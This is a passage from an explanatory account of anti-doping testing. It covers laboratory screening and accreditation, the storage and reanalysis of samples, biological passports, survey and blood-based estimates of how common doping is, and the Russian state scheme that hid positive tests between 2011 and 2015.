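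When samples arrive, laboratory staff record who received them and when, inspect the bottles, and give each sample an internal code. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) lists problems they should look for, including broken seals, mismatched numbers, leaks and an unusual difference in colour between A and B. If a problem puts the sample's identity or usefulness in doubt, the laboratory asks the agency what to do. If the agency doesn't answer within seven days, the laboratory should normally report the sample as "not analysed". An agency could exploit this rule by not replying when it wants to keep an awkward sample from being analysed. But the laboratory has to record the lack of a reply in ADAMS, and it may analyse the sample anyway, for instance if it suspects substitution.

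### Screening and confirmation

The laboratory freezes the B sample unopened and takes a small portion from the A bottle for screening, a set of tests for many substances at once. It screens this portion alongside control samples, some containing known drugs and some not, to check that the tests are working. Two people must independently review all the raw screening data.

EPO, growth hormone and synthetic testosterone need special tests that aren't part of routine screening, and the agency largely decides which samples get them. An agency that wanted to protect an athlete could order a test but leave out the analysis most likely to catch that athlete. The laboratory may add analyses itself, but it has to pay for them. A negative result therefore shows only that the laboratory didn't find the substances it tested for.

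If the screening suggests a banned drug, the laboratory takes a fresh portion from the A bottle for a confirmation test and checks again that the internal code matches the code on the bottle. This guards against a mix-up or a contaminated tube. The confirmation test must distinguish the drug from similar molecules at least as well as the screening does.

The usual method combines chromatography with mass spectrometry. The chromatograph sends the sample through a long, narrow column, and different compounds come out at different times because they travel at different speeds. The mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge, typically breaks them into fragments, and measures the fragments' masses. If a compound leaves the column at the same time as a reference sample of a drug and gives the same pattern of fragments, it is almost certainly that drug.

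For many substances the laboratory only has to show that the drug is present, although for some it must also estimate whether the amount exceeds a minimum reporting level. For others, WADA sets a threshold, and the laboratory measures three portions of the A sample. It reports a positive only if their average exceeds a limit that gives at least 95% confidence that the true value is above the threshold.

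Testosterone doping is harder to detect because the body makes its own testosterone. Laboratories can now measure the ratio of two forms of carbon in it. Synthetic testosterone usually has slightly less of the heavier form than the body's own.

An athlete may also have a medical exemption, which allows the use of a banned drug for treatment. For some drugs, the laboratory may ask the agency whether the athlete has an exemption before running the confirmation test, and it can report a negative if the agency says yes. A dishonest agency could lie, so WADA requires agencies to supply the exemption number, which WADA can check.

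At least two qualified scientists must independently review every adverse analytical finding before the laboratory reports it in ADAMS, a database that WADA runs. The laboratory normally reports within 20 days of receiving the sample. For EPO, WADA also requires a second opinion. In 1975 the European athletics body kept a reported positive to itself. An agency can no longer do that, because WADA can see the results in ADAMS, though it still sees only what the laboratory enters.

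The paperwork is also much better for positives than for negatives. A laboratory must be able to produce a full file supporting each positive, since the athlete may challenge it. It doesn't have to produce one for a negative unless a hearing or disciplinary panel asks. This is sensible if the main danger is a false accusation, but a wrongly cleared athlete won't complain, and their rivals don't know there is anything to challenge.

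### Opening the B sample

If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask for analysis of the B sample. The athlete and up to two representatives may watch the laboratory open it. They first check that the code is right and the seal is intact. If they refuse to sign because they believe someone has tampered with the bottle, the laboratory must stop and ask the agency for instructions. If the athlete doesn't come, the laboratory, in consultation with the agency, appoints a witness to make the same checks.

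If the B sample doesn't confirm the finding, the overall result is negative. The laboratory must tell WADA immediately and investigate the discrepancy. The first result may still have been right, because some substances break down in storage.

An invented example shows how much a second sample can help. Suppose laboratories analyse 200,000 clean samples a year and mix-ups cause them to report one in 10,000 as positive. They would accuse 20 innocent athletes each year. If mistakes with the B sample were equally rare and completely independent, both samples would be wrong only about once in 500 years. Real errors are not fully independent. WADA normally requires the same laboratory to analyse both bottles, so a laboratory that misreads a harmless compound as a drug may do so twice.

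The B sample also offers little protection against a corrupt laboratory, because the same laboratory tests both samples. Above all, it doesn't help expose a laboratory that hides positives, because nobody normally opens the B sample after a negative result.

### Who checks the laboratories

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2012) gives 1 January 2004 as the date when the first common laboratory rules took effect, although the 2027 edition says November 2002. The current procedure for accrediting a new laboratory can take six years or more. The laboratory's country must have a national agency that complies with the Code, must have joined the UNESCO convention and must have paid its share of WADA's budget. Anti-doping organisations must also promise the laboratory at least 3,000 samples a year. It then goes through these stages:

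| Stage | Normal time limit | Blind test samples | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 3 years | At least 10 | Training by an accredited laboratory and an inspection |
| Probation | 3 years | At least 15, over about a year | ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation |
| Final test | Within probation | At least 15, with results in 7 days | A second inspection |
| First year after accreditation | 1 year | Continuing tests | A second opinion from another laboratory before reporting a positive |

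ISO/IEC 17025 is the general international standard for testing laboratories. A separate accreditation body, usually national, checks that the staff are competent, the instruments work and the methods suit their purpose. So the laboratory answers to two outside bodies, one of which has no stake in sport.

Accreditation also limits what a laboratory must disclose at hearings. Once the accreditation body has approved a method, the laboratory doesn't have to show an accused athlete the studies behind that method or its own results in WADA's quality tests. This avoids re-arguing the science in every case, but the athlete has to rely on WADA and the accreditation body to have noticed any weakness.

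WADA continues to test accredited laboratories through its external quality assessment scheme. In a blind test, staff know the sample comes from WADA but not what it contains. In a double-blind test, the sample looks like an ordinary athlete's, so staff don't know they are being tested. Double-blind samples are the better check on everyday work, because staff may take special care with a sample they recognise as a test. WADA also requires laboratories to run their own blind and double-blind quality tests.

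Neither sort of test would catch a laboratory that cheats selectively. The East German laboratory at Kreischa could have passed both. A modern laboratory could report every WADA sample correctly and hide positives only for the few sample codes that someone had told it to protect. To expose this, another laboratory would have to reanalyse real athletes' samples that the first one reported as negative. WADA has the right to take samples and data from a laboratory for purposes like this.

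Some current rules address cases like Kreischa more directly. An accredited laboratory may not belong to, or be connected with, an anti-doping agency, a sports organisation or a government body responsible for sporting performance. It must control its own budget, staff, equipment and results. Laboratories still seeking accreditation may not accept samples directly from athletes or people acting for them, which would have ruled out the East German pre-departure checks.

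The laboratories are only partly independent, however. A laboratory may still receive research grants and other funding from governments and sports bodies, and it may be part of a state university. It must also analyse at least 3,000 samples a year, including 2,500 of urine, or WADA may suspend its accreditation. WADA set the minimum to keep staff in practice, but the minimum also gives a laboratory a reason not to upset an agency that supplies much of its work. WADA can make an exception, for instance when a laboratory loses samples because an agency has become non-compliant.

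WADA also has rules against altering data. A laboratory's software must either prevent changes to results or keep the original and log who changed it, when and why. Staff must report ethical breaches to the director, or directly to WADA if they suspect the director. These rules help only if outsiders can examine the logs and staff dare to speak. In Moscow, the authorities later falsified laboratory records before WADA could copy them.

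WADA also inspects laboratories, but it normally gives the director written notice and comes unannounced only in exceptional circumstances. Athletes get much less warning. The notice helps ensure that the right staff and documents are available, but it also gives a dishonest laboratory time to prepare.

When a laboratory fails, WADA can bar it from one kind of analysis, suspend its accreditation entirely, or revoke it. The laboratory can appeal to CAS. Reasons for suspension range from testing too few samples to breaching the ethical rules, and a laboratory that loses its accreditation has to be accredited again before it can return. During a suspension, agencies have to send their samples elsewhere, which adds delay and expense.

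### Storage and reanalysis

Agencies can revisit a negative result years later by keeping the sample frozen and having a laboratory analyse it again with current methods, which may find smaller amounts of a drug or breakdown products that nobody knew about at the time of the first test. The laboratory looks only for substances that were already on the banned list when the athlete gave the sample. WADA can order such an analysis itself and pay for it. Scientists can also search stored screening data again without opening a bottle.

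If the A sample has too little urine left, or the agency prefers not to rely on a bottle the laboratory has already opened, the laboratory opens the B sample in front of an independent witness and divides it in two. It analyses one part as a new A sample and reseals the other as a new B sample, so the athlete keeps the right to a second analysis.

The largest reanalysis programmes covered the 2008 Olympics in Beijing and the 2012 Olympics in London. The IOC sanctioned more than 60 athletes after retesting stored samples from Beijing. Retesting the London samples revealed 73 further violations, and athletes lost 31 medals. Many of the cases involved turinabol, a steroid that the East German doping programme had used decades earlier, because newer methods could detect its breakdown products for much longer after use. The IOC chose samples partly by risk, so these totals don't show what proportion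 of athletes at the Games were doping.

Reanalysis corrected the results and kept some dopers out of later competitions. It probably also deters some athletes, because they have to beat future tests as well as current ones. But late detection is a much weaker deterrent than immediate detection. In the earlier two-athlete example, a 0.20 probability of immediate detection was enough to deter an athlete whose rival was clean. Suppose the tester catches the doper only after retirement, when a ban no longer matters, and the doper has already enjoyed half the value of the prize. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of about 0.67. If the doper has already enjoyed 70% of the value, even certain detection isn't enough.

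The athletes who should have won medals lose even more. The American high jumper Chaunté Lowe finished sixth in Beijing and moved up to bronze only after three athletes who had placed above her were disqualified following reanalysis of their samples. Such an athlete can receive the medal later, but not the ceremony or the sponsorship and funding it might have brought during her career.

Long storage also reduces athletes' privacy. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes a consultation of more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions. When WADA asked about keeping whereabouts records for ten years, 32% of respondents had concerns, 43% had none and the rest were unsure. WADA kept the ten-year period in its draft because old location data can help investigators. Most respondents also supported letting agencies and federations use anti-doping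 samples for some other purposes, such as enforcing eligibility rules, although several questioned whether this belonged in the Code.

Reanalysis can't help if the bottle contains someone else's clean urine, or if nobody kept the sample. The agency that ordered the test owns the sample and can discard it. WADA lets another agency with authority over the athlete request it, but that agency has to pay for storage and any new analysis if it takes the sample.

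## Biological passports, and how much doping the tests miss (2009 to 2026)

### From the drug to its effect

A drug such as EPO can clear the body within days, but the extra red blood cells it produces stay in the blood for weeks. Some endurance athletes instead store some of their own blood and put it back before a race. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) reports that many dopers returned to this method once laboratories could detect EPO, and that there was still no accurate direct test for it. But both methods change the athlete's blood, and a tester who compares it with earlier measurements may notice the change.

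The biological passport is a record of such measurements from one athlete's successive samples. Cycling led the way in 2008, WADA introduced the passport officially in 2009, and athletics adopted it in 2011. Its blood module follows haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, and reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells. It combines the two in a marker called the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

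An athlete with a haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes has an OFF-score of 90. After a transfusion the body has more red cells than it needs, so it makes fewer new ones. If haemoglobin rises by about 7% to 160 and reticulocytes fall to 0.36%, the OFF-score rises by more than a third, to 124.

A second module follows natural steroids in urine. Their balance is fairly stable in one person and differs between people, so it can show that a sample of clean urine came from someone else. In a statement reproduced in Athletics Africa's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins*, WADA credits passport staff at the Cologne laboratory with uncovering many swapped samples in weightlifting in 2017. Their findings led WADA to investigate covertly how samples were being swapped at collection. In 2023 WADA added blood markers of steroid use and a third module for growth hormone.

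### How the expected range narrows

Cycling's earlier 50% limit on red cells was the same for every rider, but the passport gives each athlete a personal range. It starts from the population's range and moves towards the athlete's own readings as they accumulate, a method called Bayesian updating.

For example, suppose (with invented round numbers) that haemoglobin averages 150 g/L across athletes. Athletes' personal averages differ with a standard deviation of 10, and one athlete's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. The expected range for an athlete's first reading has to allow for both kinds of variation. The variances add up to 10² + 5² = 125, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2. About 99% of first readings fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the average, so the range is 121 to 179 g/L.

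Now suppose four readings average 145. The software estimates the athlete's own average by weighting each piece of information by one divided by its variance. The population average gets a weight of 1/100, or 0.01, and the four readings together get 4/25, or 0.16:

(0.01 × 150 + 0.16 × 145) / 0.17 = 145.3

The variance of this estimate is 1/0.17, or 5.9. Adding 25 for the ordinary variation between readings gives a total variance of 30.9, which is a standard deviation of 5.6. The 99% range for the next reading is therefore 145.3 ± 14.3.

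| Readings so far | 99% range for the next reading (g/L) |
|---|---|
| None | 121 to 179 |
| One reading of 145 | 129 to 163 |
| Four averaging 145 | 131 to 160 |
| Unlimited number averaging 145 | 132 to 158 |

A fifth reading of 165 would be normal for the population but well outside this athlete's range, so only the passport would flag it. Most of the narrowing of the range comes from the first reading. The range never narrows to a single value, because even a clean athlete's blood varies from day to day.

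The method detects changes, so it works less well on someone who was already doping at the first test. If the four readings had averaged 155 because of steady doping, the range would be 140 to 169, and a reading of 165 would pass.

### What happens after a flag

A flag doesn't count as a positive test, because with a 99% range, one clean reading in a hundred falls outside by chance. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* puts the number of passport blood samples at more than 30,000 a year, so chance alone could produce about 300 flags a year on a single marker.

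A 99% range also does not mean that a flagged athlete is 99% likely to have doped, because that likelihood depends partly on how many athletes dope. *Athlete biological passport*, a 2024 review, labels findings of 99.8% and above "practically proved doping", which is too strong if the percentage measures only how rarely a clean athlete would produce such a value. Suppose the passport flags 30% of dopers and 1% of clean athletes. If 100 of 1,000 athletes dope, it would flag 30 dopers and nine clean athletes. If only 20 dope, it would flag six dopers and about ten clean athletes.

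An expert therefore reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If that expert suspects doping, two more examine it, and the case proceeds only if all three agree that doping is the likely explanation. The athlete can then offer another explanation, which the panel must consider before the agency brings a charge. The procedure depends on the federation being willing to act on the experts' opinion, a weakness that Russian officials exploited in athletics.

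Altitude training, illness, blood loss and heavy exercise can all change the markers. The software allows for altitude, sex, age and type of sport, and *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* concludes that the method is fairly robust. If an athlete blames altitude, whereabouts filings show whether they reported being in the mountains.

Some cases still depend on very few readings. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes a sanctioned athlete with 43 valid samples from 2014 to 2022. Two of his haemoglobin values and two of his reticulocyte values were outside his own range, but the accusers dropped one of the haemoglobin values because he had legally donated blood. The article, which is sympathetic to him, stresses that all his values were normal for the population. That is a weak defence, because the passport exists to find changes within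 the population's normal range, but it does mean that the case rested on experts' judgment about a few unusual readings.

Agencies can also use a flag to decide whom to test next, and when. This requires less certainty than a ban, because a clean athlete flagged by mistake only has to take an extra test.

### Staying inside the range

A careful doper can take doses small enough to avoid a flag. In the haemoglobin example, an athlete with a true average of 145 who raises it by 20 g/L has about an 86% chance of exceeding the upper limit at the next reading, but one who raises it by 8 g/L has about a 9% chance. That extra 5% or so of haemoglobin could still be valuable in an endurance race. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* identifies the real passport's low sensitivity to tiny doses of EPO as a limitation. The passport may therefore do more to limit how much athletes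 dope than to stop them doping.

### Asking athletes without exposing them

Testers can count only the dopers they catch. In 2011 WADA invited a group of researchers to find out how many athletes were doping by asking them, even though they had reason to lie.

The group, led by Rolf Ulrich of the University of Tübingen and Harrison Pope of Harvard, surveyed athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, that August, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha in December. It used a randomised-response survey, in which chance determines which question each person answers. Each athlete was given a tablet computer and asked to think of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether they had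 knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw a yes or a no, but not which question it answered.

They could still work out a rate for the group. About a third of birthdays fall on the first ten days of a month, and half of those people were born between January and June, so the harmless question produces a yes from about one athlete in six. The other two thirds of athletes get the doping question. If *d* is the share who dope and *y* is the share of yes answers, then:

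*y* = 1/6 + (2/3)*d*, so *d* = 1.5*y* − 0.25

Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 550 say yes. About 400 of the athletes answered the birthday question, and 200 of those said yes. The other 350 yes answers came from the 800 who got the doping question, so about 44% of them doped.

A single yes doesn't prove that an athlete doped. But a doper who answers honestly is five times as likely to say yes as a clean athlete (5/6 against 1/6), so the protection is only partial, and some athletes may still have chosen to lie.

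*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) reports the answers of 2,167 athletes. It estimates that 43.6% of athletes in Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4% to 61.8%) had doped in the past year. The University of Tübingen gives the share of positive tests as 0.5% in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha. The surveys and tests measure slightly different things, since an athlete who doped in the winter and then stopped could truthfully say yes in August and give a clean sample the same day.

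The results took six years to appear in a journal. They were under embargo until 2016, although the *New York Times* published some of them in 2013 and a British parliamentary committee released the manuscript in 2015. The athletics federation did not approve the manuscript's submission to a journal until late 2016, so an organisation with an interest in the results had a say in when the public saw them.

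### Two methods, very different answers

Andrea Petróczi, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later questioned the estimates. She had helped invent a second method, which the group had tried at the same two events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so clean athletes should average two and dopers three. The amount by which the overall average exceeded two would then give the share of dopers.

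But the recorded averages were below two, which would mean that fewer than zero athletes doped. Somebody had clearly not followed the instructions. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes ignored the statements and picked a low number because it looked safe. In their best-fitting model for Daegu, 32% did so. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes may have lost count, since they had to add up the true statements in their heads. That assumption gives much higher estimates from the same answers:

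| Method | Doping, Daegu | Doping, Doha | Supplements, Doha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Counting survey, as modelled by Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Counting survey, as modelled by Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

The last column is a useful check because athletes have little reason to hide legal supplements such as vitamins. Other studies find that about 70% of elite athletes take them, so an estimate of 8.6% is hard to believe and casts doubt on the doping estimates from the same model. The model by Ulrich and colleagues isn't clearly right either, because it fits both sets of Doha answers better but the Daegu answers worse.

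Petróczi and colleagues also point out that most comparable surveys of elite athletes put doping between 0% and 25%. Ulrich and colleagues answer that those surveys mostly covered national or regional events, where less is at stake. A study by James and colleagues, which *Hidden figures* also cites, is harder to dismiss. They asked the same people both kinds of question and got 55.4% from the yes-or-no version and 12.8% from the counting version. But the two versions gave nearly the same answer for certain legal supplements, so losing count can't fully explain the gap.

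Careless answers alone probably didn't create the high figures. An athlete who guesses, or who always answers the birthday question, says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. About 78% of the athletes in Daegu would have had to answer this way to turn a true rate of 21.2% into an estimate of 43.6%. Careless answers can't push an estimate above 50%, and the Doha estimate was higher than that. Clean athletes who misunderstood the doping question, for instance by counting permitted medicines, could have pushed it that high.

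The yes-or-no estimates seem more credible than the low counting ones, though not accurate to within a few percentage points. After allowing for various kinds of false answer, Ulrich and colleagues treat 30% in Daegu and 45% in Doha as minimums. Even the low end of Petróczi and colleagues' confidence interval for Daegu, 9.7%, is about twenty times the share of tests that were positive there. The gap between doping and positive tests is less certain for Doha, where their interval starts at 1.8%, below the 3.6% of tests that were positive.

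### Estimates from blood

Blood samples can be used to estimate how common doping is without relying on athletes' honesty. The athletics federation took blood from all the athletes at the 2011 championships in Daegu and the 2013 championships in Moscow, 3,683 samples in all. Faiss and colleagues combined seven measurements from each sample into one score and compared the distribution of scores with those of two simulated groups, one in which nobody doped and one in which everybody took small doses of EPO. If the real distribution were a fifth of the way from the clean group to the doped one, the estimated prevalence would be 20%. Like the survey, this method gives a rate for a group without identifying anyone.

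The blood study's estimate for endurance athletes was 18% in 2011 (interval 14% to 22%) and 15% in 2013 (interval 12% to 19%). A survey figure of 44% is consistent with these estimates because the survey covered all kinds of doping and all events. A sprinter on steroids, for example, would count in the survey but not in the blood study.

The blood estimate depends on simulated groups because nobody has a real group of elite athletes known to be clean. The researchers didn't know who had been at altitude shortly before Daegu, so they assumed that half of the endurance athletes had. If dopers took larger doses than the simulation assumed, fewer of them could have shifted the scores by the same amount, and the true rate would be lower. The Moscow laboratory, which was hiding positive tests at the time, analysed the 2013 samples.

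### What a low positive rate can mean

WADA's figures for 2024, as reported in Magyar Hírlap's *WADA* (2025), cover 297,965 samples, up 3.2% from 288,865 in 2023. The positive rate was 0.78%, down from 0.80% in 2023. (The newspaper calls these results "atypical", but they seem to be adverse findings, since the 2,301 adverse findings that The Sports Examiner lists for 2023 also come to 0.80% of samples.) Laboratories now analyse almost three times as many samples as in the late 1990s, and the positive rate is half what it was then.

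The rate is the share of tested athletes who are doping multiplied by the chance that one test catches a doper. Very different situations can produce the same number:

| Tested athletes who dope | Chance that one test catches a doper | Positive tests | Dopers caught by three tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 22% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 6% |

The survey and blood estimates make the first row hard to believe for elite athletics in 2011.

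Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In 2024 India had 260 positives in 7,113 samples, or 3.7%. China had 43 in 24,214, or 0.2%, using the sample count in Goemkarponn. India may have more doping than China, or its agency may be better at choosing whom to test and when, while China may test many people who are unlikely to dope. A country where officials hid positives would also have a low rate.

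Trends in positive tests are also hard to interpret. Adverse findings rose from 1,552 in 2021 to 2,301 in 2023, and WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, called the increase in violations a sign that the system was catching more offenders. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier attributed a low number of positives partly to deterrence. Either explanation could be right, but if both a rise and a low number count as success, the figures can't show failure. A regular survey or a repeated blood study could show it, provided that the testers didn't control publication of the results.

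### Can a checker that catches few still deter?

A low number of positive tests doesn't prove that testing is useless, because a tester who deterred everyone would catch nobody. Deterrence depends on an athlete's chance of being caught if they dope. In the two-athlete example, that chance had to be 20% to deter athletes who trust each other and about 27% to deter those who don't.

The Daegu figures allow a rough comparison. If 43.6% of athletes had doped and 0.5% of tests were positive, one test caught about 1.1% of dopers, and ten such tests would catch 11%. On the lower estimate of 21.2%, one test caught 2.4% and ten would catch 21%. Surprise tests during training should do better, because athletes can prepare for tests at a championship. Even so, most athletes probably don't face enough tests to reach the threshold.

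The passport can also help by making doping less useful. Suppose dopers take small doses to avoid being flagged, and so beat a clean rival 70% of the time instead of 90%. If the harm to health and the fine stay the same, the chance of detection needed to deter doping falls from 20–27% to 8–9%. If small doses also halve the harm to health, it falls to 12–14%. A checker that misses most violations can therefore still deter some of them if it keeps the undetected ones small.

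Faiss and colleagues estimated that the share of athletes who blood doped fell from 18% to 15% after athletics adopted the passport in 2011. They had expected a decrease, but this one was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate fell from 74% to 9% in one unnamed country and from 89% to 25% in another, but rose from zero to 27% in a third. The samples from each country were small, and the study couldn't show whether the passport caused any of these changes. It also estimated only how many athletes doped, so if some had kept doping at lower doses, it would have missed that benefit.

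In November 2026 WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that sport can never fully eliminate doping (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). To find out whether doping has at least become rarer since 2011, Ulrich and colleagues proposed repeating their yes-or-no survey at a current championship.

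## How the Russian state corrupted its own testing system (2011 to 2015)

Coded samples and sealed bottles protect a test only if the agency, the laboratory and the government don't collude. In Russia, they colluded from at least late 2011 until August 2015. A deputy sports minister decided which positive tests the country's accredited laboratory would report, and the state security service learned to open and reseal the bottles.

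Most of the detail comes from Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed in May 2016 to investigate. His main witness was Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory and falsified results himself. That gave him reason to blame his superiors, so McLaren checked his account against emails, spreadsheets and the sample bottles.

### Medals at home, and tricks that had stopped working

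In 2007 the IOC awarded the 2014 Winter Olympics to Sochi, Russia. The Russian team then did badly at the 2010 Winter Games in Vancouver, and *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) identifies this failure as the trigger for the state doping scheme that followed. Also in 2010, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, appointed Yuri Nagornykh as deputy sports minister, and Nagornykh took charge of making sure that the team did better in Sochi.

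The ministry also had a more technical problem, because the existing ways of hiding doping were becoming unreliable (McLaren, 2016, *The Independent Person 2nd Report*). Many Russian athletes already doped, usually under coaches who bought and resold the drugs. The coaches relied on bribed doping control officers, who warned athletes of tests or let them hand over clean urine. But the coaches didn't understand the biological passport, which CAS accepted as evidence in 2011, and clean urine doesn't hide unusual blood values. Laboratories were also getting better at finding old steroids. In a memo that Rodchenkov says he wrote for the security service in January 2015, he wrote that turinabol could be detected for four to six months, compared with five to seven days previously. The ministry concluded that it needed to control both the doping and the cover-up centrally.

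Rodchenkov worked both on detecting steroids and on helping athletes evade detection. In 2012 he and a colleague published a method for detecting long-lasting traces of turinabol, and other accredited laboratories welcomed the method. He was also developing a mixture of steroids that tests of the time could detect for no more than three to five days. Athletes rinsed their mouths with the mixture, dissolved in alcohol, and spat it out. Officials nicknamed it "Duchess", after a Russian drink.

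### Who gave the orders

Five organisations took part:

| Organisation | Main people | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sports ministry | Vitaly Mutko, minister; Yuri Nagornykh, deputy minister | Nagornykh decided which positives to hide |
| National-team training centre, under the ministry | Irina Rodionova, deputy director; Alexey Velikodniy | Distributed the steroid mixture, collected clean urine and passed messages between the ministry and the laboratory |
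| RUSADA, the national anti-doping agency | Various staff | Told the ministry which athlete had given which sample |
| Moscow laboratory | Grigory Rodchenkov, director | Falsified results and replaced urine |
| FSB, the state security service | Evgeny Blokhin, an officer | Supplied opened bottles, moved clean urine and kept watch on the laboratory |

The laboratory was formally independent of the ministry, but witnesses told McLaren that staff who refused to cooperate would have lost their jobs. Rodchenkov said that he also had to sign a document making him an FSB agent when he became director, and that he reported to the FSB under a code name.

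WADA nearly disrupted the arrangement in 2011 without knowing it. Rodchenkov was absent that year because of illness, and Russian investigators had opened an inquiry into him. WADA asked the ministry where he was and indicated that it would appoint a foreign director if he was unlikely to return. According to McLaren, a foreigner would have made the cover-up much harder, so Mutko confirmed Rodchenkov in the post after the investigators dropped their inquiry. Rodchenkov presumably found it hard to refuse a minister who had just kept him in his job.

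The evidence about Nagornykh is fairly strong, because emails and spreadsheets record the orders his go-betweens sent to the laboratory. The evidence about Mutko is weaker. Rodchenkov says he discussed the Sochi plan with Mutko, and that Nagornykh told him the minister knew everything. Emails also attribute the decision to protect one foreign footballer in the Russian league to "VL", the initials of Mutko's first name and patronymic. McLaren could not establish whether the heads of the FSB had approved Blokhin's work.

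### How a positive disappeared

McLaren calls the routine procedure the "Disappearing Positive Methodology". It worked like this:

1. The laboratory screened the A sample normally. If the result looked positive, staff stopped work and noted the bottle number, the date, and the athlete's sex, sport and event. They did not yet know the athlete's name.
2. They sent these details to a go-between. This was at first Natalia Zhelanova, an anti-doping official at the ministry, and for most of the later period Velikodniy.
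3. The go-between gave the bottle number to RUSADA, which found the name on the doping control form.
4. Nagornykh received the name and the result, asked coaches and sports officials about the athlete, and sent back one of two orders: SAVE or QUARANTINE.
5. If the order was SAVE, the laboratory did no more analysis and entered a negative in ADAMS. It then changed its own information management system (LIMS) to agree. If the order was QUARANTINE, it completed the analysis under WADA's rules.

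RUSADA's help made the sample codes useless for hiding athletes' identities from the laboratory. Changing the laboratory's own database (LIMS) was equally important, because an inspector who compared it with ADAMS, the World Anti-Doping Agency's database, would have found the same negative result in both. The laboratory also used a version of the LIMS software that outsiders couldn't audit.

Emails from 29 October 2013, which McLaren reproduces, show how ordinary this had become. Early that morning, Rodchenkov wrote that there was an emergency because screening had found a run of positives, many from St Petersburg. That afternoon Velikodniy replied with a list of 11 athletes to save and four to quarantine. The 11 included four track cyclists with EPO in their urine and three handball players with growth hormone in their blood. One of the cyclists had finished only 13th in a national junior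 championship. Velikodniy also saved a Paralympic skier whose name he did not know, apparently because a foreign company had collected the sample. Three of the four athletes he quarantined were from France, Croatia and Azerbaijan.

The scheme generally protected medal winners and promising Russians. In the orders that McLaren collected for his first report, the ministry quarantined 88% of the foreigners, and during the 2013 World Athletics Championships in Moscow one message read "All foreigners - quarantine!" Quarantine also helped the laboratory, because reporting some genuine positives would have made its figures look less suspicious than reporting none.

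By December 2016 McLaren had records of more than 500 positive screens that the laboratory had reported as negative. He concludes that the vast majority, though not all, would have been confirmed as positives. The true total is probably higher, because Russia did not give him the laboratory's server data. Some decisions also left little written trace, because the laboratory knew to save the best-known athletes automatically and officials often discussed these athletes only in person.

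The procedure continued in 2015 while a WADA commission was investigating Russian athletics. Rodchenkov says Nagornykh thought it had become too risky and wanted to stop, but Rodionova persuaded him to carry on.

### Testing the team before London 2012

East Germany had tested its athletes before they travelled and kept home those who would fail. Russia did much the same before the 2012 London Olympics. That July, the Moscow laboratory repeatedly tested athletes to see how quickly the drugs were leaving their bodies. Rodchenkov gave each athlete a colour: red for those who would test positive in London and needed replacing, yellow for those with traces that should disappear in time, and green for those who could go.

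McLaren published part of the laboratory's list, covering 68 samples, without the names. In 47 of them the laboratory had found or suspected a banned substance or an abnormal hormone ratio, and it reported all but one of these to ADAMS as negative. The lists include an entry for the steeplechaser Yuliya Zaripova dated 17 July 2012, a few weeks before she won the Olympic title. It shows two steroids at levels that McLaren's scientific adviser considered high.

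No Russian tested positive during the London Games, partly because of the pre-departure tests and partly because Rodchenkov knew which drugs the London laboratory was least likely to detect. He says some athletes took very small doses of EPO until two weeks before they left, to avoid disturbing their biological passports. The IOC caught several of these athletes, including Zaripova, when it later reanalysed their samples.

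The Russians also made the mistake, which East Germany had avoided, of collecting many of the July samples in official numbered bottles. Each false negative in ADAMS for these samples therefore had a matching bottle of incriminating urine, and anyone who obtained that bottle before the laboratory destroyed it could disprove the entry. In 2013 the ministry switched to unofficial containers for these tests, and laboratory staff got used to handling urine in Coke bottles and baby bottles.

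### The 67 samples and the sealed B bottle

This weakness nearly exposed the scheme soon after the London Olympics. Between May and July 2012, WADA had ordered tests that produced 67 samples from Russian athletes. The Moscow laboratory had reported the positives as negative and expected to destroy the bottles after the required three months of storage. But in August WADA told the laboratory to keep them, and on 27 September WADA asked it to send them to the accredited laboratory in Lausanne.

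Rodchenkov knew that ten of the samples would test positive. According to McLaren, he worked on the A bottles the following evening. He replaced the urine in eight of them with clean urine the same athletes had given earlier, and added water, salt, sediment or instant coffee to make it resemble the urine in the B bottles. He had no clean urine from the other two athletes, so he diluted one athlete's sample and replaced the other athlete's sample with a less contaminated one of hers.

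He could not tamper with the B bottles, because nobody in Russia yet knew how to open them without breaking the cap. He relied on the rule that a laboratory normally opens the B bottle only after a positive A sample. This worked for nine of the ten athletes. The tenth, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, tested positive in Lausanne. In December 2012 she told WADA that someone had replaced the urine in the A bottles and asked it to test all the B bottles, but WADA did not. WADA had asked the Lausanne laboratory to keep all the samples, but the laboratory destroyed them in March 2013 and blamed an administrative misunderstanding.

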